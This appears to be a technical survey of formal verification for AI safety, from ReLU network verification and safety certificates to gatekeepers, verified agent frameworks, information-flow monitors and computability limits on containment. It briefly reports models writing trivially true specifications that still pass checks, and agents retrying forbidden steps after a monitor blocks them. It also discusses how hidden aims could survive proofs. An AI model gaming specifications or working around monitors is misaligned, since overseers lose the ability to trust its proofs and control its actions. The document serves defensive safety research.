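Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, because small networks can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. A network can add up one such unit for each condition in a puzzle. It can also add x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output can then reach 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was exact and fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

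The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues showed that real networks could be easier to verify. They studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" and "strong right". Each has 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier verifiers had handled 10 to 20. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out faulty advice at untested inputs.

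Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets variables violate the ReLU rule temporarily and repairs them one at a time. Only after five repairs to a unit does it split the problem into that unit's two cases. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property took about 110 hours for 41 networks and timed out on the remaining four.

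Reluplex found an input where a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A different property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so even its positive results were not fully guaranteed.

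### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP measures progress in the field. In the 2026 edition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the aircraft networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives some of the results.

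| Network | Parameters | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGGNet-16 questions all concern the same network, but they allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. The vision transformers have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Their designers reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify.

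Most of these questions concern local robustness. Others are about whether a power-grid model respects physical limits, or whether a larger input always leads to a larger output. The sentence classifiers are the closest to language models. One of them must recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The researchers draw a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence and ask whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers only the small network, not the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box. A counterexample may be a list that no real sentence would produce.

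Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. In a benchmark of such networks, one classifier correctly labels 57.2 per cent of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.5 per cent of the photographs keep the correct label when each pixel value changes by up to 8/255. With a limit of 2/255, another network labelled 83.5 per cent correctly and 66.0 per cent were proved to keep the correct label, but 6.6 per cent of the checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds. Memory also limits verification, because standard implementations need all of the relevant matrices on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from large-scale model training to spread the matrices over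 several processors.

Verifiers can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but most competitors do not produce a proof that another program could check when they answer "holds". The organisers usually discover a false "holds" only if another verifier finds a counterexample. For example, the verifier ACT answered "holds" to all 200 questions about vision transformers, far more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The designers of that benchmark had removed questions with known counterexamples, so nobody can tell from its results whether ACT has a better method or a bug. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The developers of Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier, generated its code over two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which would remove the need to trust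 such code.

### From one output to behaviour over time

A property of a single output is rarely what designers want from an agent. The robot's network chooses a speed, the speed changes the robot's position, and the new position becomes the next input. To prove that such a closed loop is safe, a verifier needs a model f of how the world responds. Reachability analysis starts with a set R₀ that contains all possible starting states and computes a sequence of sets such that

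Rₜ₊₁ contains f(s, π(s)) for every state s in Rₜ

If none of the sets up to R_T contains an unsafe state, the agent is safe for T steps. Each set is also an over-approximation, so it may be larger than necessary, and the excess can grow quickly.

Suppose the robot drives towards a vase and at every step covers half the remaining distance d. It starts between 1 and 1.5 metres away and never reaches the vase. Interval arithmetic treats the distance and the movement as independent:

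| Step | True distance | Distance by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.375 | −0.25 to 0.875 |

After two steps the analysis cannot rule out a collision, because it assumes a robot near the vase can move as far as one farther away. A method that tracks how movement depends on distance gets the exact result. The verifier CORA uses zonotopes and related sets for such problems, for example to check that a network keeps a car at a safe distance over a given period.

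### Learned certificates

Reachability analysis normally covers a limited number of steps. A certificate can cover an unlimited number, because it reduces a claim about the whole future to conditions on single steps. The three main types have these conditions:

| Certificate | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function B | B < 0 at every starting state; B ≥ 0 at every unsafe state; whenever B < 0, it is still below 0 after the next step | The agent never reaches an unsafe state |
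| Lyapunov function V | V = 0 at the target and V > 0 elsewhere; V falls at every step until the agent reaches the target | The agent settles at the target |
| Supermartingale M | M ≥ 0 everywhere; M ≥ 1 at every unsafe state; the expected value of M after the next step is never above its present value | The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of M |

The Lyapunov result also requires that V and the motion be continuous and that the agent stay in a bounded region.

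For the robot that halves its distance d to the vase, B = −d is a barrier function. B is negative at the start and at least 0 in a collision, and it stays negative because half of a positive distance is still positive. V = d is a Lyapunov function for the same robot and proves that the robot keeps approaching the vase, so proving that an agent settles somewhere does not prove that it is safe there.

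The supermartingale applies when outcomes are random. In the earlier example with three deliveries, let M be 1 once the vase is broken. While it is whole, let M be 0.271, 0.19, 0.1 and 0 with three, two, one and no deliveries left. If the robot takes the short corridor on its first trip, the expected next value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, the same as the current value. If it takes the long one, the value falls to 0.19. The expected value does not rise on the other trips either, so the probability of a breakage is at most 0.271 under any policy.

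For complicated systems, researchers can train a neural network to serve as the certificate. A verifier then checks the certificate's conditions, and researchers add any counterexamples to the training data. The conditions must hold throughout the relevant set of states, which is much larger than the neighbourhood of one input.

In the 2026 competition, one benchmark contained 12 questions about safety certificates for simple control tasks with two to six state variables. The best verifiers settled all of them, proving six certificates correct and finding errors in the other six. Another benchmark had 80 questions about a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Two verifiers settled all 80, and no other verifier settled more than nine. This benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proofs are about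 the approximation.

### Compact proofs from mechanistic interpretability

The methods described so far use little or no knowledge of what a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm that a trained network implements, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such knowledge to shorten proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The proofs give a lower bound on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

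The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The researchers examined the weights and found that the models give a number over three times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number with the most attention. They also proved that such a model answers correctly on a sequence if it answers correctly on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. A proof based on these sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, around four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

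Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations omit. The best of these took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2 per cent, and some others guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of similar length, approximations closer to the real model gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations of a network, because a poor explanation leads to a long proof or a weak bound.

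The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The unexplained parts of a model may have little effect in practice, but a proof must cover the case where their errors combine in the worst way, and the worst-case error grows quickly as more parts interact. Accuracy is also a weak safety property. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows wrong answers on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and does not limit how harmful those answers are.

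Researchers have since applied related methods to parts of language models. For example, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a model and make its internal features readable. In their example, these features indicate that a request is about cultivating a pathogen, but after a slight rewording they indicate workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

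Ladner and Althoff prove upper bounds on the difference between a layer and its stand-in, for models with up to about two billion parameters. Special training reduced this bound by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived rewording of the input, partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to rewording. Each proof covers a single layer, and the researchers could not yet combine them into a proof about a whole model.

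### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed dropping the requirement of proof. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described "heuristic arguments", which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise. A further argument can overturn the estimate.

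In the network with two units, for example, if x and y are random, each unit is positive with probability 1/2, so the first estimate of the probability that both are positive is 1/4. The estimate falls to 0, which is correct, once we notice that y − x is the negative of x − y. A proved upper bound would have been valid from the start, and later arguments could only have tightened it.

Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument doesn't have to allow for the worst case when dealing with noise. Suppose a network contains 100 unexplained terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. A proof has to allow for a total error of 1. A heuristic argument can treat the signs as independent and equally likely, which gives a typical error of only about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing proofs in this way as a possible solution to compounding errors.

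ARC hopes that such estimates could reveal rare catastrophic behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. But training may have produced many small terms that combine in one unusual situation, and an estimate that treats them as independent will be far too low until somebody finds the connection. Heuristic arguments are therefore least reliable for hidden, coordinated failures, unless researchers also have a dependable way to find such connections.

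### Robustness and harmful goals

A proof of local robustness shows that small changes to an input do not change the output, but not that the output is good. The delivery robot's network may be perfectly robust even if it drives the robot towards the vase in any lighting. The claim that an agent pursues no harmful goal concerns sequences of actions and their consequences across many situations. For a general-purpose agent, researchers have neither the world model nor the exact definition of a harmful goal needed to prove it. They can prove narrower claims, such as that the network never chooses a high speed when the measured distance is short, but every action in a harmful plan may pass such checks.

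Covering the range of possible situations is difficult, even apart from the problem of defining goals. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input up to the chosen length. A verifier that uses the weights can check many inputs at once, but it needs a manageable mathematical description of the set of inputs. Such a description exists for "all images within 1/255 of this one", but nobody has found one for "all requests that might lead the agent to seek power".

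Frontier models are also far larger than any network in these experiments. Their developers generally do not publish parameter counts, but Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. The winning verifier left more than a third of the robustness questions about that transformer unsettled.

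## Verifying the software around the agent

Researchers cannot yet prove much about a frontier model, but the model only produces outputs, which ordinary software turns into file changes, payments or motor commands. This software is usually far smaller than the model and follows rules written in a programming language, so it is much easier to verify. Suppose a neural network chooses the delivery robot's route and a short program passes the choice to the motors. If a verifier proves that the program never passes on the command "enter short corridor", the motors never receive that command from it, whatever goal the network has learned.

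Such a proof limits the effects of the network's outputs but does not establish what the network would do without the limit. A shield does the same for an agent in an MDP. Most recent work concerns programs that run language-model agents.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their version of this idea "guaranteed safe AI". The guarantee covers a whole system, which consists of an AI agent and the hardware, software and physical components around it. The definition sets one condition each for the specification, the verifier and the world model:

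- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification, and over-approximates these effects where feasible.

Under the first condition, the robot's designers would not by themselves choose the 0.01 limit on broken vases. Society could instead set a curve for how often per year harms of each size may occur.

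The second condition allows proofs and sound bounds, but also an estimate of a bound that converges to the right value as the verifier does more computation. Such an estimate can still be too low when the computation stops, so it provides no guarantee at any given time.

The third condition is the most demanding. For the robot, the world model would have to include people in the corridor, vases that somebody might add later, and the operator's reactions to anything the robot says. The objection that the world is too complex for a usable model applies most directly to this condition.

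Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for machine-checked proof, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

### Gatekeepers

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that the AI system should supply the proofs. People write a specification, and the untrusted system submits an output, such as a program, with a proof that the output meets the specification. A gatekeeper, a checked component between the AI system and the world, runs a small proof checker and releases the output only if the proof is valid. The idea builds on proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a computer runs a program from an untrusted source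 only if the program comes with a proof of safety.

For example, the robot's planner could submit a route with a supermartingale certificate that bounds the risk of a breakage. The gatekeeper checks the certificate's conditions in each of the model's eight states, so nobody has to trust the planner.

The gatekeeper also needs a safe action to fall back on when no valid proof arrives. The delivery robot can wait at the start, but inaction is not safe for every agent, such as the car on the winding road.

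A proof relative to a single world model is worth little if that model is wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and others therefore consider many theories of the world at once. Each theory starts with a prior probability and gains or loses weight as data arrive. Their bound uses a fact about the true theory τ:

P( the weight of τ ever falls below δ × its prior ) ≤ δ

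This is because data generated by the true theory do not, on average, lower its weight. The expected value of the reciprocal of its weight never rises, so the reciprocal is a supermartingale. The same argument that bounds the robot's risk of a breakage therefore bounds the chance that the reciprocal ever becomes very large.

A guardrail can therefore keep every theory whose weight is at least δ times its prior, and block an action if any of these theories gives it a probability of harm above the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept, so no permitted action has a true probability of harm above the limit.

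Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new corridor contains a vase that the robot would break on one trip in ten, and a 90 per cent chance that it contains nothing breakable. With δ = 0.05, the guardrail must account for the vase until its probability falls below 0.005. This takes 30 supervised trips without a breakage. If the vase is there, the chance of 30 clean trips is about 4 per cent, which is within the permitted 5 per cent.

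The bound assumes that the true theory is on the list. A hazard that nobody thought of has a prior of zero, and more caution about the other theories does not protect against it. A longer list helps, but each theory then gets a smaller prior and needs more evidence against it before the guardrail can ignore it, so the agent may do very little at first. For a rich set of theories, computing the weights exactly is intractable, and the bound is not guaranteed to hold when they are approximated.

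### Treating the model's output as arbitrary

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies an agentic framework, the software that calls a language model, reads its reply and carries out the chosen action. Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the language model as a procedure with no body that can return any value of the type Action. Dafny accepts the code only if the framework obeys the policy for every such value, so the proof needs no assumption about the model's training, honesty or goals.

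The proof relates two state machines. An abstract one expresses the policy, and a concrete one describes how the framework works. Dafny checks three things:

- The two machines start in corresponding states.
- For every step of the concrete machine, the abstract machine has a corresponding step with the same action.
- If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete one.

By induction, every run of the concrete machine corresponds to a run of the abstract one. Since Dafny has also proved that the abstract machine always obeys the policy, the concrete machine does too. A rejected action counts as a step with no effect.

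Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework whose interface has four kinds of action. They proved that it reads only files inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. They then compiled the verified code to Python and ran it on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only the permitted ones.

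The main assumption is "effect exclusivity", which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. The proof also assumes that the policy is the right one and that Dafny and its compiler work correctly. Moon and Varshney emphasise that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This holds for the theorem, but effect exclusivity depends on the operating system and hardware, which the proof does not cover and which a more capable model may test harder. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox, which isolates the agent's process from the rest of the computer, as a second layer.

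The guarantee is strong only if the interface is narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run any shell command", the proof shows only that the agent ran a command and does not cover the command's effects. The method also cannot express truthfulness or manipulation, which depend on what a message means.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow. A model that can see the code might write a specification that merely describes it, so Moon and Varshney normally hid the code while the model wrote the safety property. For comparison, they also ran the process with the code visible. For one program, the template for the property had no field for what the program did. The model that could see the code left the template's field empty, which made the property trivially true, just as "the robot breaks no vase on the list" is true when the list is empty. Dafny still accepted the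 proof, and the specification passed all three quality checks.

### Permissions and the flow of information

Many systems restrict agents with a list of permissions. NVIDIA's OpenShell (2026), a sandbox for agents, uses the solver Z3 to check permissions before an agent acts. A solver of this kind looks for a request that satisfies two conditions together:

allowed(request) and not safe(request)

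If the solver proves that no solution exists, the permissions allow no unsafe request of the kind described. This result assumes that the sandbox enforces the permissions and that the formulas describe requests correctly. It does not measure how often agents cause harm or how much useful work the sandbox blocks.

Checks on single requests cannot detect harm that depends on what happened earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor should allow only the first.

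Tether solves this by keeping a security label for every file. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back network requests. From the operations that the program asks the operating system to perform, it infers which of 11 abstract actions took place, such as reading, copying or uploading. A copy passes the source's label to the destination:

new label of destination = label of source ⊔ label of the destination's folder

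The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. After the copy, the report is labelled "Sensitive", so the upload rule rejects it. A chain of ten copies would also preserve the label. Tether makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows every action that Tether inferred.

Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy with 24 rules and proved seven properties of it in Lean, a proof-checking language. For example, if the agent starts without secret data, no sequence of permitted actions, however long, brings data labelled "Secret" into its working memory. Once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, the policy refuses every request for higher privileges. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them.

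The proofs concern abstract actions and assume that Tether infers these actions correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested this inference with randomly generated chains of file operations but did not prove it correct. When Tether cannot determine exactly where data went, it over-approximates. For example, if a program reads file A and later writes to file B, Tether assumes that information from A reached B.

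In recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether produced these results alongside Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that relies on a language model:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

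The 344 attacks include only those whose actions Tether can model. The researchers estimate that between a fifth and just over a quarter of the replayable runs in the benchmarks require a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted change to a program is malicious. No formal monitor can make that judgement. The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse elsewhere. Even if we treat the attacks as a random sample, catching all 344 is compatible at the 95 per cent confidence level with a miss rate of up to about 0.9 per cent.

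False alarms could matter more in ordinary use than in the benchmarks, because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether caught every attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent would mean that only about 2 per cent of blocked runs were attacks. In the tests, most false alarms involved unrequested changes to protected files, which a user might want to review anyway. But 17 of the 74 false alarms occurred because a command, such as a search through every folder, opened a secret file whose contents were not needed.

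### Detectors that make mistakes

Tether's labels are definite, but a system often has to estimate whether a file contains private data. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate the risk when such estimates can be wrong. In their example, file A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. An agent runs A through a redaction tool that fails with probability 0.1, combines the result with B and sends it to an outside company.

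If these events are independent, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file with probability

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

But the tool may fail on the kind of private data that A contains. The worst-case risk for the redacted file is then min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. If B is sensitive only in cases where the redacted file is not, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any transfer with a risk of 0.3 or more would stop this one under the second calculation but allow it under the first.

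Independence is an even worse assumption when an agent runs the same tool twice. Assuming it lowers the calculated probability of failure from p to p², but a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again.

Calculating the worst case exactly requires considering all 2ⁿ combinations of n facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead solve a smaller optimisation problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Every possible set of probabilities satisfies this problem's conditions, but so do some impossible ones. The smaller problem's maximum is therefore at least as high as the true worst case, so the bound is sound.

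This proof assumes that the designers know valid bounds on each tool's error rate and that attackers cannot change these rates. The second assumption is doubtful for a detector that reads text from strangers. The method also requires a description of what each command does to the data, which is difficult to provide when agents write their own programs.

The method blocked every test run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, at limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. On one of the two agent benchmarks, a method that assumed independence blocked 83 to 96 per cent of such runs. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run on average. Solko-Breslin and colleagues drew the error rates at random and left out the more complicated runs, for which they could not compute the exact answer. The experiment therefore shows the bound is close to the exact worst case in small examples, but does not measure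 how many real leaks the method would prevent.

The bound also becomes less useful as runs get longer. If an agent combines 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case risk is 1, compared with about 0.64 if the probabilities were independent. A monitor that uses the sound bound would then block the combined file under any limit below 1, unless the designers know something about how the errors are related.

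### Written rules and completed tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. The survey describes runtime monitoring, which checks each step just before the agent takes it, as the most mature way to enforce a specification. Its guarantees usually cover single steps or short sequences. Verification before the agent starts can cover every run of a fixed workflow, and one tool checks workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. However, most agents don't follow a fixed workflow, because they decide what to do as they go.

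The survey identifies specification as the bottleneck, because people write rules in ordinary language and a verifier needs them in a formal one. On a benchmark of planning problems, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were syntactically valid, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. These figures come from one benchmark and older models, so current models may do much better. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

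The underlying problem is that a program can easily check a formula's grammar but not whether it means what somebody intended. Suppose the rule is "never be in the short corridor while the vase is there". Two possible translations are

G( vase → ¬short ) and G( vase → F ¬short )

The first formula is correct. The second requires only that the robot eventually be somewhere other than the short corridor, so it permits a trip past the vase. Both are valid formulas, and a verifier would correctly certify that a robot that always takes the short corridor satisfies the second.

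A correct specification still does not ensure that an agent does its job. The survey uses the "safe success rate" to measure this:

SSR = tasks completed both correctly and safely / all tasks

In a study of customer-service tasks with two small open-weight models, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one step, the agents often tried another forbidden step instead of finding a permitted way to finish. Similarly, if the delivery robot's policy always chooses the short corridor and a gatekeeper always refuses, the vase is safe but no parcel arrives.

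Dantas and colleagues call this gap the "verifier tax" and again rate the evidence as very low in certainty, because no independent study has reproduced the figures. The gap is not inevitable. Agent-C, another system in the survey, makes the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. A monitor does better if it helps the agent find a permitted action, although Agent-C replaces only single actions and does not plan a safe route to the goal.

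### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification of ordinary software used to take years of expert work, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) calls it too expensive for almost everyone. AI systems have made it much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

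The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests on open-source software. Each test calls a library at a particular entry point, and the project turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the result has these conditions:

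- It covers 239 entry points in the 123 libraries.
- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.
- Under these conditions, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The proofs cover every input of up to 64 MB, about 2 to the power of 500 million possible values, whereas a fuzz test might try billions. They do not cover parts of a library that the entry points never reach. They also do not show that a library computes the right answer, so a program that returned the wrong date for every input could satisfy the theorem.

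OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. A checker goes through every line, so people need to understand only the specification, the model of the computer and the checker. In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in a widely used library that reads XML files.

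The software around an agent uses many libraries like these. If one has a memory error, a gatekeeper that depends on it may behave differently from the program its designers verified.

Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors rather than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about the complete run of a Linux program on an x86 processor. AI models produced the proof with expert guidance. Because the proof is about the machine code, it does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

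Progress in mathematics supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

This progress also weakened the case for specialised AI provers. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build gatekeepers of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. It originally planned to fund a dedicated organisation to develop the machine learning for this work. ARIA later dropped that part and concentrated on tools for modelling, specification and proof, because general-purpose models were improving fast enough to use such tools without specialised training. Choosing what to prove remains a separate step, however, and both the PocketFlow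 experiment and the survey found problems there.

### Hidden aims in verified programs

If an AI system can write both a program and a proof that the program is correct, people might be able to use its programs without trusting it. Some advocates of verified AI also expect that a full proof of correctness would leave no room for hidden aims. This is true if "full" means that the specification allows exactly one output for every input, because the system's aims then cannot affect the output.

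Few specifications are this complete. The result about the 123 libraries restricts only how a program ends, so it allows almost any output. Even a much stronger specification can allow more than one output. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data-compression format, conforms to the published standard. Each valid compressed file decompresses to exactly one original, but many different compressed files can decompress to the same original, and the standard does not determine which of them a compression program produces.

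The delivery robot's planner has the same freedom. Suppose the specification requires it to deliver the parcel in at most four steps without passing the vase, and a larger building has four routes that qualify. A planner that always takes the route past the spare battery satisfies the specification, and so does one that chooses among the four at random. Over 100 deliveries there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, permitted sequences of routes, and a proof of correctness rules out none of them.

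Designers can remove this freedom with a fixed rule, such as requiring the planner to return the permitted route that comes first alphabetically. The proof then determines the route completely, although it may still leave open the planner's running time and memory use. This works for sorting, decompression and other tasks where people can define the right answer exactly, but not for an agent that writes reports or runs a business, because people use such an agent when they can't say in advance what it should do in every situation. Its specification can forbid certain actions but must leave many others open, and the agent's goals can still determine which of these it takes.

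## What cannot be proved about an arbitrary agent

Computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, sets limits on verification that faster computers and better AI provers cannot remove. Most of the theorems behind these limits concern procedures that must work for every possible program. Designers need a proof only for the program they intend to run, so those theorems do not show that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe, as some writers conclude.

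### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts or runs forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. The program would run forever if the prediction were "halts" and halt if the prediction were "runs forever". Either prediction would be wrong, so the algorithm cannot exist.

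Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to many useful checks, because they depend on more than what the program computes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a program's description has at most 100 states. A checker can do this by counting them.

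The delivery robot shows why the theorem covers safety. For any harmless computation C, we can write a robot program that waits at the start while it runs C, then enters the short corridor and breaks the vase. If C never halts, the robot never moves, so the program breaks the vase exactly when C halts. A procedure that could decide whether each robot program breaks the vase could therefore decide whether each C halts, which would solve the halting problem.

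C can be very short. For example, it might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The robot then breaks the vase if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

If a program does harm, a simulation will show it after finitely many steps, but no length of simulation can confirm that a program will never do harm. Any formal system that proves only true statements therefore leaves some harmless programs without a proof of safety. Otherwise, a verifier could search through all possible proofs while simulating the program, and would eventually find either a proof of safety or the harm. It could then decide whether any given program is safe, which no algorithm can do.

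Sound verifiers remain possible, because a sound verifier may answer "unknown". Rice's theorem rules out only a verifier that always gives a definite answer and is always right.

### Applications to AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reduction to a superintelligent program R that receives data D about the state of the world. A function Harm(R, D) has to decide whether running R on D would harm people, and a control procedure blocks R only if the answer is yes. The paper proves that no algorithm computes Harm for every R and D, and concludes that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

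The conclusion depends on the paper's definition of containment, which requires the control procedure to allow every harmless action. A gatekeeper that blocks every action without a proof of safety would prevent the harm but would not count as containment, because it would also block some harmless actions.

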